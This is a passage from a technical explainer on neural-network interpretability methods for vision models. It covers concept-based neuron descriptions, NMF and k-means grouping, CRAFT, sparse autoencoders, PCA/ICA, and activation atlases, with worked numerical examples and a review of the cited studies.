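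Two follow-ups by La Rosa and Gilpin, both from November 2025, show that the formulas are somewhat unstable. The original search keeps only the most promising combinations at each step, so it can miss the best one. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, they built a search that always finds it, and found that 10–40% of earlier formulas were not the best available when the labelled concepts overlapped. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, they replaced the human outlines with those of a model that can outline any object a user names. From the weakest range of activations to the strongest, the two versions shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels. Agreement was lowest for the strongest activations, where names are supposed to be most reliable. Some disagreements were only in wording, such as "CD player" and "video player" for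 what was probably the same object. In other cases, the images shared a visual pattern that was not in the list of concepts.

The formulas are also easy to misread. "AND NOT car" means that the activations do not overlap with cars, not that a car would suppress the channel. Hesse and colleagues tested for suppression by pasting in patches of the concepts marked NOT by the method on which Clustered Compositional Explanations builds. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with the marked concepts, so the concepts had practically no more effect than random patches.

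### One description for the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas are hard to take in, and propose a single weighted list of concepts instead. For a channel like number 136, it might be

predicted activation = 3 × P(snow) + 1 × P(dog)

where P(snow) is the probability that the image contains snow. The weights here are invented. A ski slope with P(snow) = 0.9 and no dog gets a prediction of 2.7, while an indoor dog with P(dog) = 0.9 gets 0.9. The description thus covers the strong responses and the weak ones without dividing them into ranges. A model that matches images with words supplies the probabilities, and a computer finds the weights that best predict the channel's activations over all the training images, strong and weak. It uses at most ten concepts, and adds one only if it improves the predictions enough. The lists for ResNet-50 averaged 4.7 concepts.

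To show that such a description is better, researchers need a test that covers the whole range too. The most common test asks people whether a description fits the top-activating images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. If a channel responds only to spaniels, the description "dog" has perfect recall because every top image contains a dog, but it is a bad description because most dogs don't activate the channel.

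Oikarinen and Weng therefore used each description to predict activations on 10,000 new images, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the true values. For the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38 for their lists and 0.19 for the best of three earlier methods, all of which focus on the highest activations. The model that made these predictions came from the same family as the one that helped write the lists, which could have favoured them. With a model from another family, both scores fell, but the lists still scored higher, at 0.30 against 0.17.

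Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, repeated the comparison with human judges. Asking three people about every image would have cost about $600 per description. They cut the cost roughly 150-fold by choosing the most informative images and allowing for the judges' errors, which affected about 13% of answers. Across two vision models, the weighted lists again performed best overall, ahead of newer methods that use language models to write descriptions.

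Even the best descriptions miss most of what a channel does. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng replaced each channel's true activations with those predicted from its list, and measured how much the network's loss changed. On their scale, 1 means the loss did not change, and 0 means it changed as much as it does when every activation is replaced with the channel's average. The weighted lists scored 0.07, and no earlier method scored above about 0.02. Better concept lists or a better predicting model might raise these scores, but Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the difficulty is that many channels may have no simple description.

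## What does grouping neurons show, and what does it lose?

If many channels have no simple description, a single channel may be the wrong thing to describe. Channels often respond together. For example, a dog's head tends to activate several ear detectors and a snout detector at the same positions. Merging these channels into one group gives the user fewer pictures to look at, and the group's pictures may also have more in common than those of any one channel. But merging leaves out weak responses and the differences between the group's members, and some of the model's decisions depend on these.

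### Clusters and overlapping groups

In hard clustering, each channel joins exactly one cluster, with the channels whose activations most closely track its own. *TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) clusters the hidden neurons of a small network that sorts patches of outdoor photographs into seven classes, such as grass, sky and cement. It groups neurons that respond similarly across the training data, though its framework also allows clusters to overlap. It then trains a decision tree to imitate the network by asking a series of questions, each about one cluster. For one patch, the first question ruled out grass, path, sky and window, and ruling out cement took three more. These questions are easy to follow, but they describe the tree, which may reach the same label as the network by a different route.

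Hard clustering puts each channel in only one group, which works badly for polysemantic channels. *PURE*, by Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, shows a channel that responds to both mazes and hairy dogs. If it joins a cluster of dog detectors, that cluster will also become active for mazes. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) instead makes each group a weighted set of channels, so one channel can belong to several groups, for example with a weight of 0.8 in a dog group and 0.5 in a maze group.

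### A layer with five channels

A layer's activations form a block, but NMF works on a matrix, a table of numbers with rows and columns. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore flattens the block. For mixed4d, this means writing the 196 positions one below the other, each with its 528 activations, to get a matrix A with 196 rows and 528 columns. NMF then approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices:

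A ≈ ZDᵀ, where no entry of Z or D is negative

Each column of D lists every channel's weight in one group, and the matching column of Z lists how active that group is at every position. The computer searches for the Z and D that minimise the sum of the squared differences between A and ZDᵀ. (The raised T means that D's rows and columns are swapped so that the two matrices can be multiplied.) With six groups, Z and D contain 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers, compared with 103,488 in A.

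A made-up layer with five channels and four positions is small enough to factorize by hand. The last two columns of the table are Z.

| Position | Loose ear | Long ear | Snout | Grass | Collar | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The ear and snout channels always respond in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, so a single group with the weights (2, 1, 1, 0, 0) covers all three. A user would probably call it "dog head". The other group, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), is "grass". At position 4, both groups have an activity of 1, so the approximation is

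1 × (2, 1, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1, 1, 0)

The two groups reproduce every activation except the collar's 0.5. The squares of all the activations add up to 46.25, and the square of 0.5 is 0.25, so the groups leave out about 0.5% of that total. A computer would reduce this to 0.4% by adding a small amount of collar to both groups.

The ban on negative numbers means that groups can only add to one another. If negative numbers were allowed, a group could stand for "dog head minus grass", and a second group could cancel the subtraction elsewhere. The ban suits GoogLeNet, whose activations are never negative. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that the ban makes the groups less efficient at reproducing the activations but that they seem more independent and meaningful, which is an impression from working with the groups rather than a test result.

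*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that several methods solve this same problem under different rules. In k-means, a common form of hard clustering, each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In the example, k-means has to treat position 4 as either dog or grass, and it can't represent position 1 as a stronger version of position 2. The best two clusters leave out about 10% of the squared activation.

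Real layers do not factorize as neatly as the invented one. Fel and colleagues applied NMF and k-means to the last layer of ResNet-50, using 16,000 images from each of ten classes. On a scale where 0 is a perfect reconstruction, the error was 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. The k-means clusters changed less across different subsets of the images, but Fel and colleagues judged NMF the better compromise because it can describe an image as a mixture.

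### What the group names leave out

Suppose the network is choosing between "Labrador retriever" and "dingo", a wild dog. Without the collar, "dingo" would lead by 1 point. Each unit of collar activation moves the result 4 points towards "Labrador retriever", so the collar's activation of 0.5 adds 2 points and "Labrador retriever" wins. A display of the two groups would reproduce more than 99% of the squared activation but omit the response that decided the class. Squaring makes such an omission more likely, because an activation of 4 counts 64 times as much as one of 0.5.

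The name "dog head" also leaves out the proportions inside the group. A group with the weights (1, 1, 2, 0, 0) would probably get the same name, although snouts dominate it and loose ears dominate the original. For attribution, this difference matters. If the gradients for "Labrador retriever" are 0.2 for each ear channel and 0.9 for the snout, one unit of the original group contributes

2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.5

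and one unit of the snout-heavy group contributes 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.2. Someone who knew only that the network had detected a "dog head" could not tell which figure applied. A display can list the weights beside the name, but in a real layer the list may have hundreds of entries.

### Why the groups fit only one image

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that reusing the groups from one photograph on another would not be effective. This is because the factorization uses only the 196 rows of one image and merges whatever occurs together there. In the example, ears and snouts always appear together, but a photograph of a wolf might contain a position with the activations (0, 0, 3, 0, 0), a snout without floppy ears. The best approximation using "dog head" is half a unit, (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). This leaves out 83% of the squared activation at that position and adds floppy ears that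 the wolf does not have.

A new factorization for the wolf photograph could give the snout its own group. The user would then have to interpret a new set of groups for every image, and a name learned from one photograph might not apply to the next.

Even for one image, there may be several equally good sets of groups. Suppose the example had no position 3, the only place where grass appears alone. The network would then have detected grass only at position 4, next to a dog's head. The second group could be "dog head on grass", with weights (2, 1, 1, 1, 0), instead of "grass". Position 4 would be one unit of this group and none of "dog head". The error is the same either way, so the factorization gives no reason to prefer either name.

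### What to factorize, and into how many groups

Factorizing activations gives groups that summarise what the network detected. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that a user with a different question can instead factorize gradients to summarise what would change the output, or attributions to summarise what produced it.

For example, suppose the gradients for "Labrador retriever" over "dingo" are the same at every position: 0.1 for each ear channel, 0 for snout and grass, and 4 for the collar. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives the attributions. The collar now accounts for 93% of the squared total and would dominate the most prominent group, while grass drops to zero. In the gradient matrix, all four rows are (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 4), so one group reproduces it exactly. That group has a large collar weight even at positions 1 to 3, where there is no collar, because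 a collar there would have raised the score. Grouping activations, attributions and gradients therefore gives three different summaries of the same image and network. Each is correct for its own question, but a user who took the activation groups for causes would be misled.

Plain NMF is a poor fit for gradients and attributions, which can be negative, so researchers have to adapt it or use another factorization. The article also describes a way to align groups in one layer with groups in a later one. The method splits each activation according to how much it contributes to each later group, so a channel that plays different roles in different places can fall into different groups. The article presents this method with little confidence that it is the best one.

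Dreyer and colleagues found some evidence that attributions can produce cleaner groups. They clustered the 100 images that most activated a channel, once by the activations in the channel's own layer and once by attributions, meaning how much each channel in the layer below contributed to the channel's response. Activations depend on everything in a photograph. Two photographs that activate a channel that responds to vegetation on the horizon can have very different activations across the layer just because one contains an aeroplane and the other a boat. Attributions depend mainly on what drives the channel, and clusters based on them contained more similar image patches. The researchers measured similarity with an image model, so the result does not show that people would find the clusters clearer.

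The user also has to choose how many groups to make. In the five-channel example, one group leaves out about 22% of the squared activation, two leave out less than 1%, and three leave out nothing, because the collar gets its own group. In a real layer, the share left out usually shrinks gradually as groups are added, so no number is clearly right. Fewer groups are quicker to read but mix more things together, and adding groups eventually produces something like the original list of channels.

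### Learning groups once for a whole class

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) learns the groups once for each class instead of recomputing them for every image. It collects the images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, and cuts crops from them. For each crop, it averages each channel's activations over all positions, so one crop becomes one row of the matrix. NMF then finds the groups. To describe a new image, it keeps D fixed and calculates only how active each group is. For the class "chain saw", six groups seemed to stand for the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

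A group can help to reproduce the activations without affecting the label, so CRAFT estimates importance in a separate step. It scales the groups up and down at random and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output is due to each one. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential groups seemed to stand for dirt and for ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow. This plausibly explains the mistake, but the researchers named the groups by interpreting the crops.

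When a group is hard to understand, CRAFT splits it. It takes the 10% of crops in which the group is most active and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the features. To test whether this helps, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops and asked them to find the odd one out, which came from a different group of the same class. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Lay people were right 61% of the time with the original groups and 67% with the subgroups. Machine-learning experts improved from 70% to 75%, a difference that could be due to chance.

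In a harder test, people studied examples and then predicted the network's label for new images. The table gives their average accuracy over three sessions.

| Task | No explanation | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 94% |
| Leaves | 75% | 86% |
| Two species of fox | 60% | 52% |

Predicting a label is closer to explaining a decision than spotting an odd crop is, and the improvement for huskies and wolves is very large. The researchers chose the husky and wolf task to test whether people could discover a bias in the network, so a few recurring visual cues may have been enough. The groups did not help at all with the foxes, which were meant to represent complex failures. Participants also did not have to put a rule into words. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some groups are difficult to label and that NMF can have more than one solution, although their results varied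 little between runs.

### Are groups easier to recognise than channels?

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), which predates their clicking task, compares single channels directly with NMF groups. The revised version of March 2026 reports three experiments with 481 participants, 392 of whom met the inclusion criteria. Participants did the choice task of Borowski and colleagues, in which people see examples and then pick the image that strongly activates a unit.

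They tested 80 channels in each of two networks and paired each channel with an NMF direction. To find that direction, they took the 300 images that activated the channel most and used CRAFT to factorize the whole layer's activations into ten groups. They kept the group that was most often strongest across those images. If the channel responds to a mixture of things, this direction should isolate one of them.

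In their first experiment, the weakly activating examples could come from any category, so people could sometimes succeed by elimination, as in the corn example. The other two experiments therefore matched the categories of the weakly and strongly activating examples.

| Network | Weakly activating examples | Single channels | NMF directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
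| ResNet-50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

NMF directions did better every time. In ResNet-50, matching the categories nearly doubled the lead, from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so elimination does not seem to explain the advantage. But the matching was imperfect, and Colin and colleagues say it only partly solved the problem. The directions were also at least as important to the networks' outputs as the channels, so the advantage did not come simply from irrelevant patterns being easier to recognise.

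ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored nearly the same with single channels, but ResNet-50 scored higher with NMF directions. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition, which makes its channels look less interpretable than its features are. To test this, they measured how concentrated each direction is in one channel, where 0 means an even spread over all channels and 1 means a single channel. (The "dog head" group scores 0.49 and "grass" scores 1.) The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. This is modest support, because the difference is small and a feature can be spread over several channels without superposition.

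All these scores measure whether people recognised a pattern, not whether they could name it. By the same calculation as for Borowski's results, people could have named the pattern in at most 70% of the matched ResNet-50 trials with directions and 52% of those with channels. The experiments also tested groups built around one channel at a time, so they do not show how recognisable the groups would be if researchers factorized a whole layer over all kinds of images.

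### Thousands of narrow features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the opposite approach to a handful of broad groups. It describes the layer with thousands of narrow features, of which only a few are active at once. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is a list of activations a, such as the 528 activations at one position of mixed4d. One part of the SAE, the encoder, turns a into feature activations z, and the other part, the decoder, uses z to rebuild the original list:

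z = max(0, W(a − b))

â = Dz + b

Here â is the reconstruction, and W, D and b are numbers that the SAE learns. Each column of D is a direction, as in NMF, but it can contain negative weights. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The left-hand term is the squared error, and the other term penalises activity, so the SAE uses a feature only if it reduces the error enough. In the five-channel example, suppose one feature stands for the collar alone. Its best activation is then 0.5 − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The activation is 0.4 when λ = 0.2, but zero when λ = 1. An SAE can therefore keep the collar that two NMF groups leave out, but only if the penalty is low enough.

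An SAE learns its features from a large collection of images, so a name given to a feature on one image can carry over to another. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers of GoogLeNet, with up to eight times as many features as channels. The SAE split one channel, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton also found curve detectors for orientations that no single channel covers.

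Another channel responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split this channel mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised λ, the double-curve feature grew weaker and the single-curve features grew stronger. This suggests that the double-curve feature was a mixture, but also shows that the features depend partly on λ, which the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic test.

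*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides a broader measurement, using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had up to 64 times as many features as the layer had units, of which about 20 could be active at once. The study scored each unit and feature by how similar the images that activate it are, up to a maximum of 1. The best original unit scored 0.01. The best feature scored at least 0.57 in an SAE of the same width as the layer, and 1.00 in the widest SAEs. Having more features to pick from can't explain the same-width SAE's improvement over the layer, but it may explain the further improvement in the widest ones. A feature that responds only to a few near-identical photographs would also score highly. When 71 people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, they agreed with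 the score 79% of the time.

SAEs also reconstruct activations better than NMF does, though their features vary more between runs. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 2,000 directions for DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels. A standard SAE accounted for about 90% of the variation in the activations, and two variants of NMF for 67% and 55%. The researchers then repeated the training from a different random start and matched each direction with the closest one from the other run. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.54 for the SAE and about 0.93 for the NMF variants. Fel and colleagues' rough interpretation is that half the SAE's features recur in the second run and half are new, but the same average could also mean that nearly all of them recur in an altered form. Either way, names given to the features from one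 run may not fit those from the next.

They address this by keeping each direction close to a weighted average of real activations, which raised the similarity to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes this result. If both runs start from the same directions, they can end up with similar directions without having converged. Directions that stay near the average of the data will also look alike, whatever the method has learned. The second objection applies to any method, so the NMF scores need the same check.

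Narrow features can be very specific. Among 16,000 features, Fel and colleagues found one that responds to barbers but not to their clients. But narrow features are not always easier to understand. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs can reconstruct activations well while many of their features remain hard to interpret. There are also far more features to look through. If 20 are active at each of 196 positions, one photograph produces 3,920 feature activations, whereas six NMF groups produce six maps.

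Part of this length comes from splitting a single feature into many. Suppose a layer represents the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle, using two channels. If only one SAE feature can be active at a time, keeping the squared error below 1% requires each feature's direction to be within about 5.7 degrees of every angle it covers, so the full circle takes 32 features. If two could be active at once, three would be enough to reproduce every angle exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that such splitting is unavoidable when a feature has more dimensions than the number of units allowed to be active and the error has to stay low. It proposes applying the penalty to groups of directions instead of single ones, so that all the orientations of a curve can count as one feature.

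## What does reducing activations to a few dimensions reveal?

The orientation of a curve varies continuously, so a list of separate features is an awkward way to describe it. Dimensionality reduction can find continuous quantities more directly. It replaces the hundreds of activations at a position with a few scores, each of which places the position along an axis. Researchers can then look for a visual property that changes steadily along that axis, and sometimes they find one with an ordinary name. But the usual methods choose axes by statistical rules, so an axis can summarise the activations well without corresponding to anything a person could state.

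### How an axis differs from a group

Suppose one channel prefers broad stripes and another prefers fine ones.

| Stripes | Broad-stripe channel | Fine-stripe channel | Score on the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very broad | 4 | 0 | −2.83 |
| Broad | 3 | 1 | −1.41 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fine | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Very fine | 0 | 4 | 2.83 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts each channel's average, which is 2 for both channels here. It then finds the weights that make the scores vary as much as possible, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to 1. In this case the weights are −0.707 and 0.707, so very fine stripes score

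−0.707 × (0 − 2) + 0.707 × (4 − 2) = 2.83

This one axis describes both channels without loss, and a user could call it "fineness". NMF would instead give two groups, "broad stripes" and "fine stripes", and treat medium stripes as a mixture of them. An axis runs between two extremes with the average at zero, whereas a group's value is zero when the group is absent and positive when it is present to some degree.

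With more channels, PCA adds further axes. Each captures as much of the remaining variation as it can while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones. This constraint can produce axes that are valid summaries of the activations but that we have no words for. For example, suppose fineness and contrast vary independently and by equal amounts, and move the activations in directions 60° apart. PCA can't use both directions as axes. Its first axis lies halfway between them and measures fineness plus contrast, which accounts for 75% of the variation, and its second measures the difference.

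Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes, not necessarily at right angles, whose scores are statistically independent, so knowing one score doesn't help predict the others. In this example, it can recover fineness and contrast separately, unless both follow a normal distribution.

### A test with known answers

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tested these methods on an artificial layer whose true axes they knew. The layer had 28 Gabor filters, which detect small patches of stripes and resemble the detectors in GoogLeNet's first layer. The filters differed only in the frequency, angle and phase (where the light and dark bands fall) of the stripes.

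The researchers collected the layer's activations, applied each method and took evenly spaced points along every axis. For each point they optimised an image to produce that point's pattern of activations, which gave a row of pictures per axis. They looked for a property that changed along each row. ICA recovered frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, perhaps because its axes must be at right angles to each other. NMF recovered none. The results were the same with three axes and with six.

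Dey and colleagues found no meaningful variation along the NMF rows of images, but this may be due more to how the images were made than to NMF itself. The optimisation matched the proportions of the activations and ignored their overall size. If the other groups stay at zero, every point along an NMF group has the same proportions, so the whole row should show the same image. PCA and ICA add the average activation back in, which makes the proportions change along the row. Dey and colleagues suggest instead that NMF's ban on negative numbers was responsible.

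They also tried PCA and ICA on the first two layers of GoogLeNet, with 16 axes each. Earlier work on individual channels had led them to expect seven properties: the frequency, angle and phase of stripes, and four colour contrasts such as orange against blue. ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed green–red contrast in both layers and frequency in the first.

These successes depend on how the researchers read the pictures. Dey and colleagues warn that people notice the changes they expect, and the researchers had no numerical way to check their readings. The names can also be slightly too broad. One row that counted as "frequency" shows vertical edges becoming more closely packed, so it might be little evidence about horizontal ones. Such readings would be harder to trust in later layers, where the channels are more varied and nobody has a ready list of properties to look for.

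### Eight channels that measure one angle

Even when one property explains every channel, PCA may not return it as an axis. Suppose eight channels respond to the direction θ of an edge, and channel i responds most at its preferred direction θᵢ:

rᵢ = 1 + cos(θ − θᵢ)

The preferred directions are spaced every 45°, from 0° to 315°. They cover the full circle because an edge that is bright on the left differs from one that is bright on the right. An edge at 60° activates the 45° channel at 1.97 and the 225° channel at 0.03.

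If all directions are equally common, each channel's average is 1. Subtracting it leaves

rᵢ − 1 = cos θ cos θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ

Only cos θ and sin θ depend on the edge, so two axes are enough to describe all eight channels exactly. PCA can use the weights ½ cos θᵢ for the first axis and ½ sin θᵢ for the second. The scores are then 2 cos θ and 2 sin θ, and each axis accounts for half of the variation.

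Because the two axes are equally strong, PCA could just as well return any other perpendicular pair in the same plane. The table compares them with a pair turned by 30°.

| Edge direction | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Turned axis 1 | Turned axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0 | 1.73 | −1 |
| 60° | 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 180° | −2 | 0 | −1.73 | 1 |
| 300° | 1 | −1.73 | 0 | −2 |

Both pairs reproduce all the activations. In practice some directions will be slightly more common in the sample, and this will determine the axes, but the axes will then reflect the photographs rather than the channels. ICA doesn't help either, because the scores lie on a circle, which looks the same however the axes are turned, and no choice of axes makes the scores independent.

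PCA compressed the eight responses into two scores with no loss, but none of these axes is the angle. An edge at 60° and one at 300° have the same score on axis 1, so you can't tell them apart from that score alone. Someone still has to find the angle, the variable a person could state, by plotting both scores together, noticing the circle and checking that moving around it corresponds to turning the edge. After that, "the direction of the edge" and the formula predict all eight responses.

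The artificial filters of Dey and colleagues were an easier case. Their angles ran only from 0° to 90°, so a single axis could cover the range without looping back. This may be partly why ICA could find an axis for angle at all.

### Principal components against neurons

In most layers nobody knows the true axes, so researchers can only compare one basis with another. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared principal components, the axes that PCA finds, with single neurons (their term for whole channels) in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They wanted explanations to be both interpretable and complete, where "complete" means that an explanation accurately reflects what the network does.

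Their first measure of completeness was the share of the variation in activations that a set of axes accounts for. In the layer they call fc1, the first 42 principal components account for 80% of it. Reaching 80% with individual neurons takes the 2,782 that vary most, out of 4,096. PCA was bound to need fewer axes, because it chooses them to make this share as large as possible. But the size of the gap shows that the neurons' responses overlap heavily.

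Variation is also an imperfect guide to importance because, like raw activation, it depends on each channel's arbitrary scale. Rescaling a channel could make it dominate the first principal component without changing the network's answers.

The second measure avoids this problem by using the network's answers. Dey and colleagues removed components or neurons cumulatively, starting with those that varied most, and recorded the accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers of AlexNet, removing the leading components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of leading neurons. This result was not guaranteed, but a component usually draws on many neurons, so removing one component can disturb the layer much more than removing one neuron.

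To measure interpretability, they showed 22 participants two rows of pictures for each component or neuron. One row was ordered along the axis and the other was shuffled, and participants had to pick the one with a coherent transition. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants did better on average with components than with neurons in every layer, with the widest gaps in conv2, fc1 and fc2.

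This is good evidence that people can see a gradual change along the leading components. But the test doesn't show whether they can name what is changing, because they could have picked the right row just by noticing that neighbouring pictures looked alike. Rows for components that vary more may also be easier to pick because their two ends are further apart.

Some evidence suggests that single channels are easier to match with human concepts than most other directions are. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many different labelled concepts the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer detect, then rotated the layer's axes at random. The rotation loses no information, as in the eight-channel example, but it reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%.

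The two AlexNet results are compatible, because leading principal components are not random directions and a person can choose an ordered row without having a name for it. The most interpretable directions may be neither channels nor principal components. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found directions between the channels that scored higher than individual channels on an automated index of interpretability. Some of these directions combined only a few channels and scored higher than any of them.

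### A map of a million activations

A list of 42 components is still long and doesn't show how they relate to one another. A two-dimensional map puts everything in one view. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues made such maps for GoogLeNet in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They ran one million ImageNet photographs through the network and took the activations at one random position in each. For the layer mixed4c, this gave a million lists of about 500 numbers each. The UMAP algorithm then placed each list as a point on a plane, with similar lists close together.

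A million points are too many to look at, so they drew a grid over the plane and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they optimised an image to produce a similar pattern of activations, then arranged the images on the grid to form an atlas. They also used attribution to label each cell with the class to which its activations contributed most.

The atlas for mixed4c has animal heads at the top left. Fur and the backs of animals appear below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and water. Carter and colleagues also traced paths along which one property seemed to change: the number and size of fruits, the number of people, or how blurred a plant was. These properties have ordinary names, but they vary along curved paths rather than straight axes. The researchers drew the paths after seeing the map, and they caution that they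 do not know what the paths look like in the original activations.

Averaging can produce pictures of things the network never detected together. Suppose a cell lies on the border between two regions. Half its positions have activations of 4 for fur and 0 for grass, and the other half have the reverse. The average is 2 for each, so the picture may show furry grass even though no position contained both. A finer grid would reduce this risk but give the user more pictures to look at. Carter and colleagues compare choosing the grid size to choosing the width of the bars in a histogram, and note that the wrong width can hide important features.

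Flattening also distorts distances. Four activation patterns can all be equally different from one another, but four points on a sheet of paper can't all be the same distance apart. If they are the corners of a square, for example, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides. With hundreds of channels, many such distortions are unavoidable. Some patterns that are close in the network end up far apart on the map, and the distance between two distant regions may mean very little. Different settings, or a different algorithm such as t-SNE, can produce a different map from the same activations.

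The map also doesn't show how activations combine. If a layer detects dogs and grass separately, it can represent "dog on grass" by combining the two, but the atlas gives the combination its own place with no link to either one. The layout isn't comparable between layers either, because similar features appear in unrelated places.

An atlas can still lead people to a statement that yields correct predictions. To compare "grey whale" with "great white shark", Carter and colleagues placed activations from left to right by which of the two classes they supported more, and used t-SNE only for the vertical arrangement. One picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball. They guessed that the network used the same detector for stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white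 shark".

The researchers tested ten patches of this kind, for several pairs of classes, on 1,000 training images of the class in question. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two in five images, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner for the patch. They had selected the examples by hand and tested only one model, so these rates don't estimate how often an atlas will lead to a correct guess. It also matters that the left-to-right position had a meaning before anyone looked at the map, whereas the vertical position was used only to keep similar pictures together.

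### Features that vary continuously

Researchers now also study how sparse autoencoders represent continuous quantities like the eight-channel angle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "manifold" for a smooth curve or surface on which activations lie, such as the circle of edge directions. Its experiments used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, so they bear on vision models only by analogy. In that model, the days of the week lie around a loop, and colours lie on a curved surface that represents hue and lightness. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's possible answers also changed gradually, so the model seems to use the curve.

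An SAE can represent a whole curve with a small, fixed group of features whose activations change as the quantity changes. Or it can tile the curve with features that each respond to one stretch, much as each of the eight channels responds most to one direction. Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial data containing known circles, spheres and other shapes. The small groups appeared most clearly when about four features could be active at once. When fewer could be active, the SAEs split the shapes across unrelated features, and when more could be active, they spread the shapes across many redundant features.

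Five kinds of SAE trained on the language model mostly learned a mixture of the two arrangements. They needed many more features to reconstruct a curve than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to years with a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who examined one of the final-digit features might accurately name it "years ending in 7", but that name would give little hint that the features together represent a date.

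This may also explain why SAE features vary between training runs. If two runs cut the same curve into different stretches, their features will not match one to one, but both sets can be valid. The names would then differ between runs even though the quantity they describe was the same.

To find the curve, researchers must identify which features belong together. Features on different parts of the curve need not have similar directions and may seldom be active at the same time. In the eight-channel example, the 0° channel is strongest when the 180° channel is inactive, so a method that groups only channels that respond together would separate them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of features that were active together much more or much less often than their individual frequencies would suggest. This method grouped the right features for colours, days and temperature, but comparing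 the features' directions did not.

The same method also found a curve they had not been looking for, which they interpret as the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Because features that respond to parts of several curves make the groups unreliable, they regard the method as a workaround until someone designs one that learns whole curves directly.

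## Can people and models name what a feature responds to?

Someone still has to put a method's results into words, whether they are channels, groups, axes or sparse-autoencoder features. Most of the experiments with people so far tested only whether they could recognise a pattern. To test naming, researchers have asked people to describe features they had never seen. They have also had computers generate descriptions and use them to predict responses to new images. People's descriptions fit the images better than chance, but people agree only partly on what to write. Automatic descriptions fail to predict most of a unit's activity.

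### Pointing and describing

In the main experiment of their May 2026 study, Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers, which cut a photograph into small square patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from photographs with class labels. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images so that people can adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. All six are about the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

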